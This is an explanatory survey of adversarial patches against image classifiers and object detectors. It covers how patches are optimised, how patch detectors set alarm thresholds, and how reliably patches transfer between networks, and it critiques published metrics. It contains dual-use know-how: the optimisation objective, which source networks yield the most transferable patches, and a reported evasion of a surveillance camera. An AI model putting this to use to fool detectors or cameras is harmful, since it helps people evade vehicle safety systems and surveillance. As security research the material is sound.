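# Adversarial patches across convolutional networks: transfer, detection and setting a threshold for each model

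## What is an adversarial patch, and what does it mean to detect one?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make an image-recognition network give a wrong output. The attacker prints the patch on a sticker, poster or shirt and places it in view of a camera. The standard demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a widely used network at the time, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

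Anyone who runs such a network has to worry about whether a patch will fool it and whether they would notice an attempt. To notice attempts, they can use a *patch detector*, a defence that raises an alarm when an image contains an adversarial patch. Both questions are more complicated when the attacker made the patch on a different network from the one under attack, as attackers outside a laboratory often must.

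### From image to feature maps to output

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides a small window of weights, a *filter*, across that grid. At every position it multiplies the pixels under the window by the weights, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is an *activation*, and the grid of activations that one filter produces is a *feature map*. For instance, a filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives activations near zero on a blank wall and large ones wherever a dark area has a bright area to its right.

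Each layer has many filters, so it turns the image into a stack of feature maps, which the next layer's filters then run over. (Researchers often sum the stack into a single grid and call it the layer's feature map.) An activation in the first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels, while one deep in the network depends on a large part of the image. The last layers produce the output, which for a classifier is a probability for each class. The usual version of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes. An *object detector*, such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence.

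Feature maps keep the layout of the image, so a patch in the lower left corner of a photograph disturbs the lower left corner of the map. Training sets the filter weights, so two networks trained separately have different filters and produce different activations from the same photograph, often on quite different scales.

### How an attacker makes a patch

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Making a patch uses the same machinery with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the pixels of the patch to lower an *attack loss*, which is small when the network gives the output the attacker wants. At each step the attacker draws some photographs, pastes the current patch into each at a random place, size and angle, runs the network, and computes how each pixel of the patch would have to change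 for the average attack loss to fall. Then the attacker nudges the pixels that way and starts again with fresh photographs and fresh placements. In symbols, the attacker is looking for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; l \sim L,\; t \sim T}\Big[\,\ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f(A(p, x, l, t))\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph from the training set $X$, $l$ a location, and $t$ a transformation of the patch such as a change of size, angle or brightness. The operator $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, $f$ is the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random draws. Brown and colleagues wrote the objective as maximising the log-probability of a chosen class ("toaster"), which is the same as minimising its negative. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer can take the network's ordinary loss on the correct answer and put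 a minus sign in front of it.

One patch can work against any background because its optimisation averages over photographs. It also averages over transformations, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and named Expectation Over Transformation. Earlier attacks optimised a single fixed image, and the result often stopped working when the camera moved, the light changed or the sensor added noise. Athalye and colleagues simulated those disturbances during optimisation, drawing new ones at every step, so that the pattern had to succeed on average across them. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso succeeded less often, in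 59 photographs. The patterns covered the whole surface of these objects, but Brown and colleagues used almost the same method for patches.

Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of transformations an attack must withstand, the larger the change the attacker has to make. For patches, this means covering a larger area. An attack on one known image can succeed by altering a single pixel of a 32-by-32 picture, whereas a patch that has to produce a chosen class on any photograph, at any position, must cover far more of it. Optimising the patch still helps a great deal. When Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, it fooled the networks much less often than an optimised patch did. Such a control matters in any patch experiment, because even a meaningless square can hide the object the network is supposed to find.

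The older and better-known sort of adversarial example is faint noise spread over the whole image. The attacker may change every pixel, but only by up to a small bound $\varepsilon$, so that a person sees no difference. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed single noise patterns that each made networks misclassify most natural photographs. With a patch, the attacker may set the pixels inside one region to any value but may not change any outside it. This makes patches more practical against real cameras. *DPatch* (2018), an early paper on patches against object detectors, points out that an attacker can seldom alter every pixel that a webcam or a self-driving car records.

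The patch is visible to people, and it may also stand out to the network. Brown and colleagues suspected that it works by being far more salient to the network than any real object. A classifier has to give one label to a scene with several objects in it, so it learns to go by the most prominent one. If that is right, the patch's strength should also show in the network's activations. In *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) found *over-activation* where the patch lay, meaning activations far above those in the same layer on clean images. Several patch detectors look for this over-activation.

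### Source network and target network

The *source network* is the network the attacker used to optimise the patch. The *target network* is the network the defender runs, where the attacker then tries the patch. A patch *transfers* if it also causes errors in a target network other than the source network.

Whether an attacker needs transfer depends on how much they know about the target. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can use the target as the source. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST classes *adaptive attacks*, in which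 the attacker also takes the defences into account, as white-box. For patches, it helps to separate knowledge of the network from knowledge of its defences, because an attacker can have a perfect copy of the target network without knowing that a patch detector runs beside it.

Brown and colleagues tested the black-box case by optimising one patch on four ImageNet networks together and trying it on a fifth. A printed patch also had some effect on an unrelated phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Results depend heavily on the target. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) took patches optimised on three networks, tried them on ten, and found damage ranging from slight to severe. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Bill Swearingen developed patterns on 11 open-source detection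 algorithms, then in August 2026 tested a patterned Toyota Yaris against a camera from the surveillance firm Flock. This was also a black-box test, because Flock's network is not public.

### Anomaly scores and error rates

A typical patch detector computes one number for each image, the *anomaly score*. A higher score means the image is more suspicious, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds the *alarm threshold*. The *true-positive rate* is the share of patched images that trigger an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean images that do.

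Suppose a patch detector gives five clean images the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five patched images the scores 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and each choice trades one error for the other:

| Alarm threshold | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
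| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the *AUC*, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In this example, five patched and five clean images form 25 pairs. The patched image scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88.

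The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling all ten scores leaves it at 0.88, but a threshold kept at 0.50 then flags three of the five clean images instead of one. A high AUC therefore shows that a good threshold exists but not where it is. The AUC also doesn't account for how rare patches are. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a camera that takes 10,000 ordinary pictures a day will produce about 100 false alarms a day, even if no patch appears.

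### Alarm, saliency and confidence thresholds

Papers in this field use "threshold" for at least three different things, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

A *saliency threshold* is the cutoff a patch detector uses to decide which activations or image regions count as important. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes a common form of it, a fraction β of the largest activation in the feature map. If β is 0.5 and the largest activation is 8, every activation of 4 or more counts. The detector then examines the remaining activations, for instance by checking whether they cluster together, before classifying the image. The paper's own detector, also called SpaNN, applies 20 saliency thresholds from 0 to 0.95 in turn and feeds the way the pattern changes between them to a small network, which outputs an anomaly score between 0 and 1. Its main claimed advantage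 is that it doesn't rely on a fixed saliency threshold, but it still needs an alarm threshold to set how high a score must be for an image to be flagged.

Rossolini and colleagues' patch detector, Z-Mask, similarly separates its inner cut-offs from its alarm threshold. Supervised training fits the cut-offs that pick out suspicious regions, while the researchers use a ROC curve to choose the alarm threshold. The separation is less clear in Themis, an earlier patch detector. It has one cut-off for important activations and another for how densely they must fill a window, and it raises an alarm if covering such a window would change the network's output. Themis has no anomaly score to vary, so Byrd Victorica and colleagues had to vary its two inner cut-offs to draw a curve for it. Its curve and SpaNN's appear on the same plot but show the effects of varying different parameters.

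The *confidence threshold* is the confidence below which an object detector does not report an object. Object detectors have this threshold whether or not patches are a concern. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports, citing Swearingen, that the Flock camera saves a photograph only if it is at least 75% confident that it sees a car. Its confidence was above 90% for the bare Yaris. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well. When an object's confidence falls below the threshold, the detector leaves it out of the output without raising an alarm, so a defender who wants an alarm has to compute a separate anomaly score.

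### Fooling a network and leaving a trace

A patch is *effective* on an image if it changes the target network's output for that image, and otherwise *ineffective*. The same patch can be effective on one photograph and ineffective on the next. Whether it also leaves a trace that a patch detector can pick up is a separate matter, so a patch that arrives at a target network can meet any of four fates:

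| | Detectable trace | No detectable trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective** | The output is wrong, but the defender has a warning and can discard it | The output is wrong and nobody knows |
| **Ineffective** | The output is unaffected, and the defender learns that someone tried | Nothing happens and nobody knows |

The defender can shift patches between the columns by changing the alarm threshold, but catching more patches this way also causes more false alarms. The threshold doesn't affect which row a patch falls in, since that depends only on the patch, the image and the target network.

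Byrd Victorica and colleagues count an alarm on an ineffective patch as a true positive, even though the network's answer was still right. This convention is sensible because the patch was there, and an attacker whose first attempt fails may come back with a better one. But the design of some patch detectors prevents them from raising this alarm. Themis compares the network's output with and without the suspicious region, and covering a patch that had no effect usually leaves the output unchanged. In tests on ImageNet photographs with a single patch, Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured the share of images, clean and patched together, that each patch detector judged correctly. Themis scored 97.7% when the patches were effective and 59.2% when they were ineffective, where random guessing would score 50%. Jedi, which also checks whether masking changes the output, fell from 89.1% to 49.8%.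 SpaNN, which uses first-layer activations and ignores the output, scored 96.7% and 96.4%.

So a true-positive rate means little unless we know which patches were tested. A test on effective patches alone would have put Themis slightly ahead of SpaNN. The comparison also shows that a patch can fail to fool a network and still produce a clear signal in its first layer. However, the researchers had optimised those failed patches on ResNet-50, the network they were attacking, one image at a time. A patch optimised on another network was not tuned to ResNet-50's filters, so it might fail to fool ResNet-50 without activating those filters much.

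## How often does a patch made on one network fool another?

Published answers range from almost never to nearly always. Some of that range comes from real differences between networks and between patches, and some from how researchers count. By one measure, a set of patches can fail against the network MobileNet-V2 more than 95% of the time, while by another the same patches reduce its accuracy by a third. This section therefore explains the measures first.

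### Measures for classifiers

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, use three quantities. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the network ranks first on photograph $x$, $x_p$ for the same photograph with the patch pasted in, $y$ for the correct class and $y_a$ for the class the attacker wants. Then

$$C = \Pr[\hat{y}(x) = y], \qquad R = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_p) = y], \qquad S = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_p) = y_a]$$

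where $\Pr$ is the share of test photographs. $C$ is the clean accuracy, $R$ the accuracy under attack and $S$ the attack success rate. The accuracy lost is $C - R$ in percentage points, or $(C - R)/C$ as a share of what the network had to lose.

Other researchers define attack success more generously. They take the photographs that the network classified correctly and count any wrong answer after the patch goes in:

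$$U = \Pr[\hat{y}(x_p) \neq y \mid \hat{y}(x) = y]$$

$U$ can never be smaller than the relative accuracy loss. Suppose the patch changes the network's answer from right to wrong on a share $a$ of all photographs, and from wrong to right on a share $b$. Then $C - R = a - b$, so $U = a/C \geq (C - R)/C$. If a paper reports "attack success" without defining it, and the figure is below the relative accuracy loss, the figure cannot be $U$.

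An attacker who needs a stop sign to pass for a speed limit sign cares about $S$, while one who just wants the network to fail cares about $U$. A blank square over an object also causes errors, but if those errors spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, any particular class would come up in about one photograph in a thousand. A value of $S$ well above 0.1% is therefore good evidence that the optimised pattern has an effect beyond covering the object. Accuracy loss doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding part of the picture.

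### Measures for object detectors

A box returned by an object detector usually counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. *Precision* is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but usually adds more wrong boxes. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the *average precision* (AP) for one class, and its mean over the classes is the *mean average precision* (mAP). Many papers also average mAP over ten IoU minimums from 0.5 to 0.95, the convention for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

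The relative drop in mAP is

$$D = \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

An object detector whose mAP falls from 0.50 to 0.40 has a relative drop of 20%, and one whose mAP falls from 0.20 to 0.10 has a relative drop of 50%, though both lost 0.10. In a paper, a "relative" drop may be either the percentage or the plain difference. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, report a "relative" drop but describe it as the difference between the two mAP values.

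Some papers instead give an attack success rate for object detectors, which is the share of objects that the detector fails to report with high enough confidence and an accurate enough box. This rate depends on the cut-offs chosen for confidence and box accuracy, while mAP covers every confidence threshold.

### The transfer rate and the matrix

To compare a patch's performance away from home with its performance at home, researchers divide one success rate by the other:

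$$T_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the success rate on target network $j$ of a patch optimised on source network $i$. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. In a simulated street, a patch optimised on a model called Dolphins succeeded 76.0% of the time on Dolphins and 58.3% on another model, OmniDrive. The transfer rate $S_{ij}/S_{ii}$ is therefore 58.3/76.0, or 0.77. These models combine a vision network with a language model, so the results are weak evidence about convolutional networks, but the transfer rate is calculated the same way for both.

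Transfer rates can mislead because they divide a patch's success rate on the target model by its success rate on the model it was optimised on. A patch optimised on a third model, LeapVAD, succeeded 65.2% of the time on Dolphins, and one optimised on OmniDrive succeeded 61.7% of the time, so they pose nearly the same threat to Dolphins. Yet their transfer rates are 0.91 and 0.73, mainly because the LeapVAD patch succeeded less often on its original model (71.7% against 84.4%). In the extreme, a patch that succeeds 5% of the time on every model has a perfect transfer rate of 1 but is almost useless.

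Published transfer rates are worth recomputing from the raw numbers. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive, slightly more often than on LeapVAD itself, so the formula gives 1.01. Fernandez and colleagues report 0.85, the result of dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive.

Transfer results fit naturally in a matrix with one row for each source network and one column for each target network. The diagonal holds the cases where source and target are the same. The average of a row, excluding the diagonal, measures how well patches made on that source transfer to other networks, and the average of a column measures how vulnerable that target is. Results from one pair of networks can't replace the full matrix, and neither can results from one direction, because a patch may transfer well from A to B but badly from B to A.

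### What would a plain square have done?

To measure what optimising a patch adds beyond hiding part of the object, an experimenter has to cover the same area with an unoptimised patch and subtract its effect from that of the optimised one.

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested clothing patterns meant to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, with plain white, plain grey and random noise as controls. With an IoU minimum of 0.5, the object detector YOLOv2 failed on 13% to 17% of the images with these controls, and Faster R-CNN failed on about 6%. A pattern with a 5% success rate on Faster R-CNN in this setting would therefore be no more effective than the controls.

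The results of the same test depend heavily on the IoU minimum. When Huang and colleagues raised it to 0.9, plain white clothing counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the best optimised pattern. Object detectors seldom place a box that exactly, so at this setting nearly everything counts as a detection failure and the comparison is uninformative.

The choice of control patch also matters. Bayer and colleagues tried both noise and a range of greys. Noise hardly affected results on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, but lowered mAP much more on COCO. All their networks were sensitive to the exact middle grey. They suspect that the networks learned to treat it as filler, since training software often pads images with that shade. If they are right, a mid-grey square is not a neutral control, and an experimenter who used no other would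 underestimate the effect of the optimised patches.

The closest control is a pattern of the same kind, in the same colours, without the optimisation.

 

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, optimised the layout of coloured cells in camouflage made from fixed palettes. It compared each result with random layouts in the same palette, so any difference between the two must come from the layout.

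### ImageNet-Patch on ten classifiers

The most detailed results on classifiers use patches from Pintor and colleagues, who published a ready-made set so that others could test networks without optimising their own patches. The set has ten patches, each aimed at one class, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised each patch on the summed attack loss of three convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), using only 20 training photographs per patch, with random rotations and shifts. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels and covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image.

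Kumar and Agarwal pasted these patches into 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ran ten networks on the patched images. The first four columns of figures below give accuracy in percentages or percentage points. The relative losses are calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Network | Clean accuracy | With patch | Points lost | Relative loss | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (source) | 64.62 | 8.38 | 56.24 | 87% | 26.26% |
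| ResNet-18 (source) | 76.08 | 29.78 | 46.30 | 61% | 46.11% |
| SqueezeNet (source) | 66.62 | 10.45 | 56.17 | 84% | 58.00% |
| XceptionNet | 74.94 | 38.88 | 36.06 | 48% | 8.33% |
| VGG-16 | 78.30 | 46.45 | 31.85 | 41% | 11.74% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.46 | 47.39 | 29.07 | 38% | 10.93% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.06 | 51.62 | 26.44 | 34% | 4.49% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.70 | 60.85 | 21.85 | 26% | 7.04% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 85.10 | 82.68 | 2.42 | 3% | 0.71% |
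| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 85.74 | 83.71 | 2.03 | 2% | 0.67% |

MobileNet-V2 loses 26 points of accuracy, yet the attack's reported success rate is only 4.49%. Kumar and Agarwal don't define success, but it can't mean any wrong answer on a photograph that the network first got right, because the inequality above would then put the rate at 34% or more. It must mean something narrower, almost certainly that the network predicts the attacker's chosen class, as in Pintor and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues report success rates of 25.6% on AlexNet, 43.1% on ResNet-18, 61.0% on SqueezeNet and 9.0% on GoogLeNet. These are all within about three points of Kumar and Agarwal's figures for the same networks, which supports this reading.

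How well a patch appears to transfer depends on the measure. Average success is 8.5% on the five convolutional networks not used in the optimisation and 43.5% on the three sources, a transfer rate of about 0.2, which suggests poor transfer. Average accuracy loss gives a higher ratio of 0.55, with 29 points lost on those five and 53 on the sources. The measure also changes how the five networks rank. XceptionNet loses the most accuracy but is only third by success. MobileNet-V2 has the lowest success but loses more accuracy than ResNet-50.

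The success rate shows that these patches seldom make an unfamiliar convolutional network give a chosen answer. The accuracy loss shows that the network often gets the picture wrong anyway, which may be all the attacker needs. But a blank square would also have caused some of that loss, and Kumar and Agarwal report no such control. The two transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, lost barely two points of accuracy to the same patches. This suggests that most of the photographs were still recognisable with 5% of the area covered, but it doesn't replace a control, because a transformer may cope better than a convolutional network with a missing region.

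Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches, and each network's accuracy with those followed its clean accuracy almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. With the optimised patches, across 127 networks, the correlation fell to 0.85. The optimised patches therefore reduced accuracy much more in some networks than in others with similar clean accuracy, which is hard to explain just by the patch covering part of the image. But they published the comparison as plots, without a control figure for each network, so readers cannot reliably tell how much of MobileNet's loss came from the covering and how much from the pattern.

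The top-five rate is a better sign that something specific transfers. On GoogLeNet, the attacker's class came first in 9.0% of photographs and was among the top five in 32.6%. The figures were 10.6% and 31.7% on Inception v3, and 1.7% and 8.3% on MobileNet. By chance, the class would reach the top five about 0.5% of the time. In many photographs, then, the patch raised the score of its class on a network it was not made on, but not enough to put that class first.

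The gap between accuracy loss and success rate is widest for networks that had *adversarial training*, meaning they were trained on attacked images to learn to resist them. Three such versions of ResNet-50 lost between 13 and 16 points of accuracy to the patches, while the success rate stayed at or below 0.5%. Pintor and colleagues conclude that patches still cause errors in these networks, but not the ones the attacker chose. This fits the numbers, but without a control figure, much of the loss could come from the patch covering part of the image.

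Targeted transfer between convolutional classifiers can be much higher than 4% to 12%. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested a patch meant to work only when an attacker plays ultrasound at a camera, which disturbs its image stabiliser and blurs the picture in a known way. They optimised one version on three VGG networks together and another on three ResNets. The VGG version succeeded on five other networks between 32% and 49% of the time, and the ResNet version between 26% and 52%. On MobileNet-V2 the two reached 33% and 46%, about seven and ten times the 4.49% that Kumar and Agarwal found with ImageNet-Patch. The TPatch test was also stricter in one respect, since the patch had to be harmless without the blur.

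The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause. They used different source networks and different target classes, and the target class matters a great deal. When Zhu and colleagues attacked Inception v3 directly, the success rate was over 99% when the target was "traffic light" and 0.04% when it was "trolleybus". A low success rate for one published set of patches is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from others.

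Patches optimised on classifiers have little effect on object detectors. Kumar and Agarwal put the ImageNet-Patch patterns into COCO photographs and ran Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO. The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell from 36.88 to 33.62, and that of YOLOv11 from 45.66 to 41.51. All five detectors lost between 7.9% and 9.1% of their mAP. Such a uniform loss is about what one would expect if the patches mostly just blocked part of the image, but again there was no control to test this.

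### Object detectors up to 2024

Most transfer experiments on object detectors use patches designed specifically to attack them, usually by hiding a person from the detector. In an early systematic study, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues optimised patterns to lower the scores that object detectors use to indicate that a box contains an object. They then measured transfer between object detectors, datasets and classes of object, and tested printed posters and clothes. They also optimised patterns on several object detectors together, as Brown and colleagues had done with classifiers.

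Zhu and colleagues later measured transfer among three object detectors, using one patch to hide an object and another to make the network report an object that wasn't there. The average success rate was 86% between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, which have similar designs, and 49% between either of them and Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, whereas YOLO does both in one pass.

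They also drove a small autonomous vehicle towards printed patches and recorded the approach with a phone. Patches meant to hide a stop sign worked in 98.3% of frames on networks other than the one they were made on, and patches meant to create a stop sign worked in 64.2%. These figures slightly overstate the attack's success, because they come from the best run of 150 consecutive frames in each video. Blur without any patch hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, so blur can't be the sole cause. The hiding patch may have worked by covering the sign, since it was placed directly on it, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it destroyed features any network would need. The 64.2% is better evidence of transfer, because an ordinary square board would not normally be mistaken for a stop sign.

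Bayer and colleagues produced the largest matrix of this period. They optimised 280 patches, ten on each of 28 real-time object detectors, nearly all from the YOLO family. They used INRIA photographs to optimise each patch to lower the detector's highest score for a person. To test a patch, they placed it at the centre of each person's box, always at the same relative size, and measured the fall in mAP on both INRIA and COCO.

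Patches made on larger networks usually transferred better than those made on smaller networks from the same group. The patches that transferred best came from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, and the larger networks in those two groups were also among the hardest to fool with patches made on other networks. The patches that transferred worst came from the two smallest YOLOv8 networks, the YOLO-NAS group and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer. The pattern was much the same on COCO, even though the patches had been optimised on INRIA.

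Patches from almost every other group hurt the YOLO-NAS networks more than YOLO-NAS's own patches did. The transfer rate would then be above 1, because the YOLO-NAS patches were so poor. Since a patch does not always work best on the network it was optimised on, a defender who tests a network only with its own patches may underestimate the danger. The study is two years old and gives its matrices as heatmaps, so it is better evidence for which source networks yield effective patches than for how often a patch succeeds.

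### Three studies from 2026

Huang and colleagues optimised clothing patterns on five object detectors (three YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based D-DETR) and tried each pattern on the others. Transfer within the YOLO family was strong. The pattern from YOLOv5, for example, succeeded against YOLOv2 87.05% of the time. Patterns from YOLO succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time. Plain clothing succeeded about 6% of the time, so the bottom of that range shows no transfer and the top shows a modest effect. Transfer was stronger from D-DETR to the YOLO networks (about 74%) than from YOLO to D-DETR (16.19% to 61.90%).

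Another table in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. Huang and colleagues' pattern, made on YOLOv2, succeeds against Faster R-CNN 79.24% of the time at a minimum IoU of 0.5, far above the matrix's maximum of 29.90% for any YOLO source. Seven older patterns in that table, also made on YOLOv2, succeed between 20% and 30% of the time, which is consistent with the matrix. The low range therefore has more support, but the paper doesn't show that YOLO patterns in general fail on Faster R-CNN.

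Strong transfer within the YOLO family does not always extend to its newer versions. When Huang and colleagues tried the YOLOv2 pattern on newer versions, YOLOv8n still found 63.81% of the people, YOLOv10n 67.05% and YOLOv12n 92.38%. Most of the older patterns left all three above 92%. The YOLO family spans nearly a decade of redesign, and YOLOv12 includes attention layers like those in transformers.

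Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report much stronger transfer. Their method, TriPatch, simultaneously attacks the confidence of each box, its position, and the step that removes duplicate boxes. They tested transfer among eight object detectors (seven YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN). On INRIA, no patch left any target with an mAP above 44.25%, and many left less than 15%.

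Yan and colleagues calculated these percentages by treating each network's output on the clean photograph as the truth, so its clean mAP is 100% by definition. An mAP of 40% on the patched photograph measures how closely the network's output agrees with its clean output, including any mistakes in the clean output. The loss in percentage points therefore equals the relative drop, but the values aren't comparable with an ordinary mAP.

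The matrix is also labelled inconsistently. Its headings put the source networks in the columns, but the accompanying text puts them in the rows. For pairs of YOLO and Faster R-CNN on INRIA, patches leave an mAP of 1% to 37% in one direction and 32% to 44% in the other. If the headings are right, the larger drops come from YOLO patches tested on Faster R-CNN. If the text is right, they come from Faster R-CNN patches tested on YOLO. Under either reading, every YOLO patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by at least 55 points.

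Yan and colleagues didn't test a noise or grey patch as a control, but their comparison with older attacks gives a rough substitute. The weakest of these, UPC, lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 38 points. If UPC covered the same area as TriPatch, covering alone can't account for more than 38 points, and at least 17 points of TriPatch's 55-point drop must come from its pattern.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a Fraunhofer paper, optimises its pattern against a single source network, YOLOv10b. The pattern is built from 256 points, each with a colour from a fixed palette, and every pixel takes roughly the colour of the nearest point. The optimisation moves the points but doesn't change their colours.

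The pattern had very little effect when pasted onto people as a square. AP on COCO was 0.45 with a random layout and 0.39–0.42 with an optimised one. When the pattern covered all of a person's clothing in rendered scenes, it cut AP from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29. Recolouring an optimised layout with another palette removed nearly all of its effect, so the shapes and the area covered cannot explain the result alone.

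The clothing patterns transferred well to other YOLO networks. Across versions 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average AP was 0.37 lower than with random layouts, about the same as the loss on YOLOv10b itself. The losses ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. Some of the smallest networks lost less than larger ones, but the researchers point out that their AP started about 20 points lower and so had less room to fall. Comparing relative drops would have been fairer.

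The designs differ in several ways that bear on the results:

| | Huang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Clothing, about 85% of the body | Patch on the body | All clothing, fixed colours |
| Sources | Five object detectors | Eight object detectors | YOLOv10b only |
| Measure | Share of failures | mAP against clean output | AP lost against control |
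| Control | White, grey, noise | None | Random layout, same colours |
| Images | Rendered, seen from above | INRIA and COCO photographs | Rendered people |

The sharpest disagreement is over YOLO and Faster R-CNN, where Huang and colleagues' matrix shows weak transfer and Yan and colleagues' shows severe damage. The different measures explain part of this gap. If a box shifts slightly, it can still pass an IoU minimum of 0.5, so the attack counts as a failure, but the shift can lower an mAP that also averages over stricter minimums. Extra false boxes also lower mAP without hiding anyone. The attacks differ too, since TriPatch targets box positions and duplicates as well as confidence. The missing control also inflates Yan and colleagues' figures by an unknown amount, up to 38 points on the rough estimate above. Separating these effects would require running both patterns on the same photographs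 with the same measure.

Two patterns may have affected YOLOv12n differently because one was made on a more closely related model. Huang and colleagues' pattern barely affected it, while the Fraunhofer camouflage lowered its AP by 0.27. The first was made on YOLOv2, released in 2017, and the second on YOLOv10b, a much closer relative. The Fraunhofer researchers chose YOLOv10 because Bayer and colleagues had already found it to be one of the best source models.

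## Why does a patch made on one network fool another?

The results on YOLOv12n suggest that a patch transfers better when it is made on a network closely related to the target. Related networks have similar layers and output stages, often share training images, and probably learn similar features as a result. Any of these similarities could explain the transfer.

Some of the published explanations compete, and others describe the same thing at different levels. Most of the experiments behind them used faint noise over the whole image, so each explanation still needs to be tested with patches.

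### Gradient alignment

The most precise explanation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The *gradient* of a network's loss is a list with one number for each pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Write $g_t$ for the target network's gradient on a photograph $x$, and $g_s$ for the source network's. If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the photograph, the target's loss $\ell_t$ becomes approximately

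$$\ell_t(x+\delta) \approx \ell_t(x) + \delta^\top g_t$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_t$ but can compute $g_s$. With a budget that limits the length of the change to $\varepsilon$, the best they can do is to spend all of it in the direction that raises the source's loss fastest:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert}$$

Putting this change into the first formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

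$$\Delta\ell_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The damage is the size of the change, times the target's sensitivity, times the cosine. If the cosine is 1, the transferred attack works as well as one made directly on the target. If it is 0, the attack does nothing, and if it is negative, the attack makes the target's answer slightly better.

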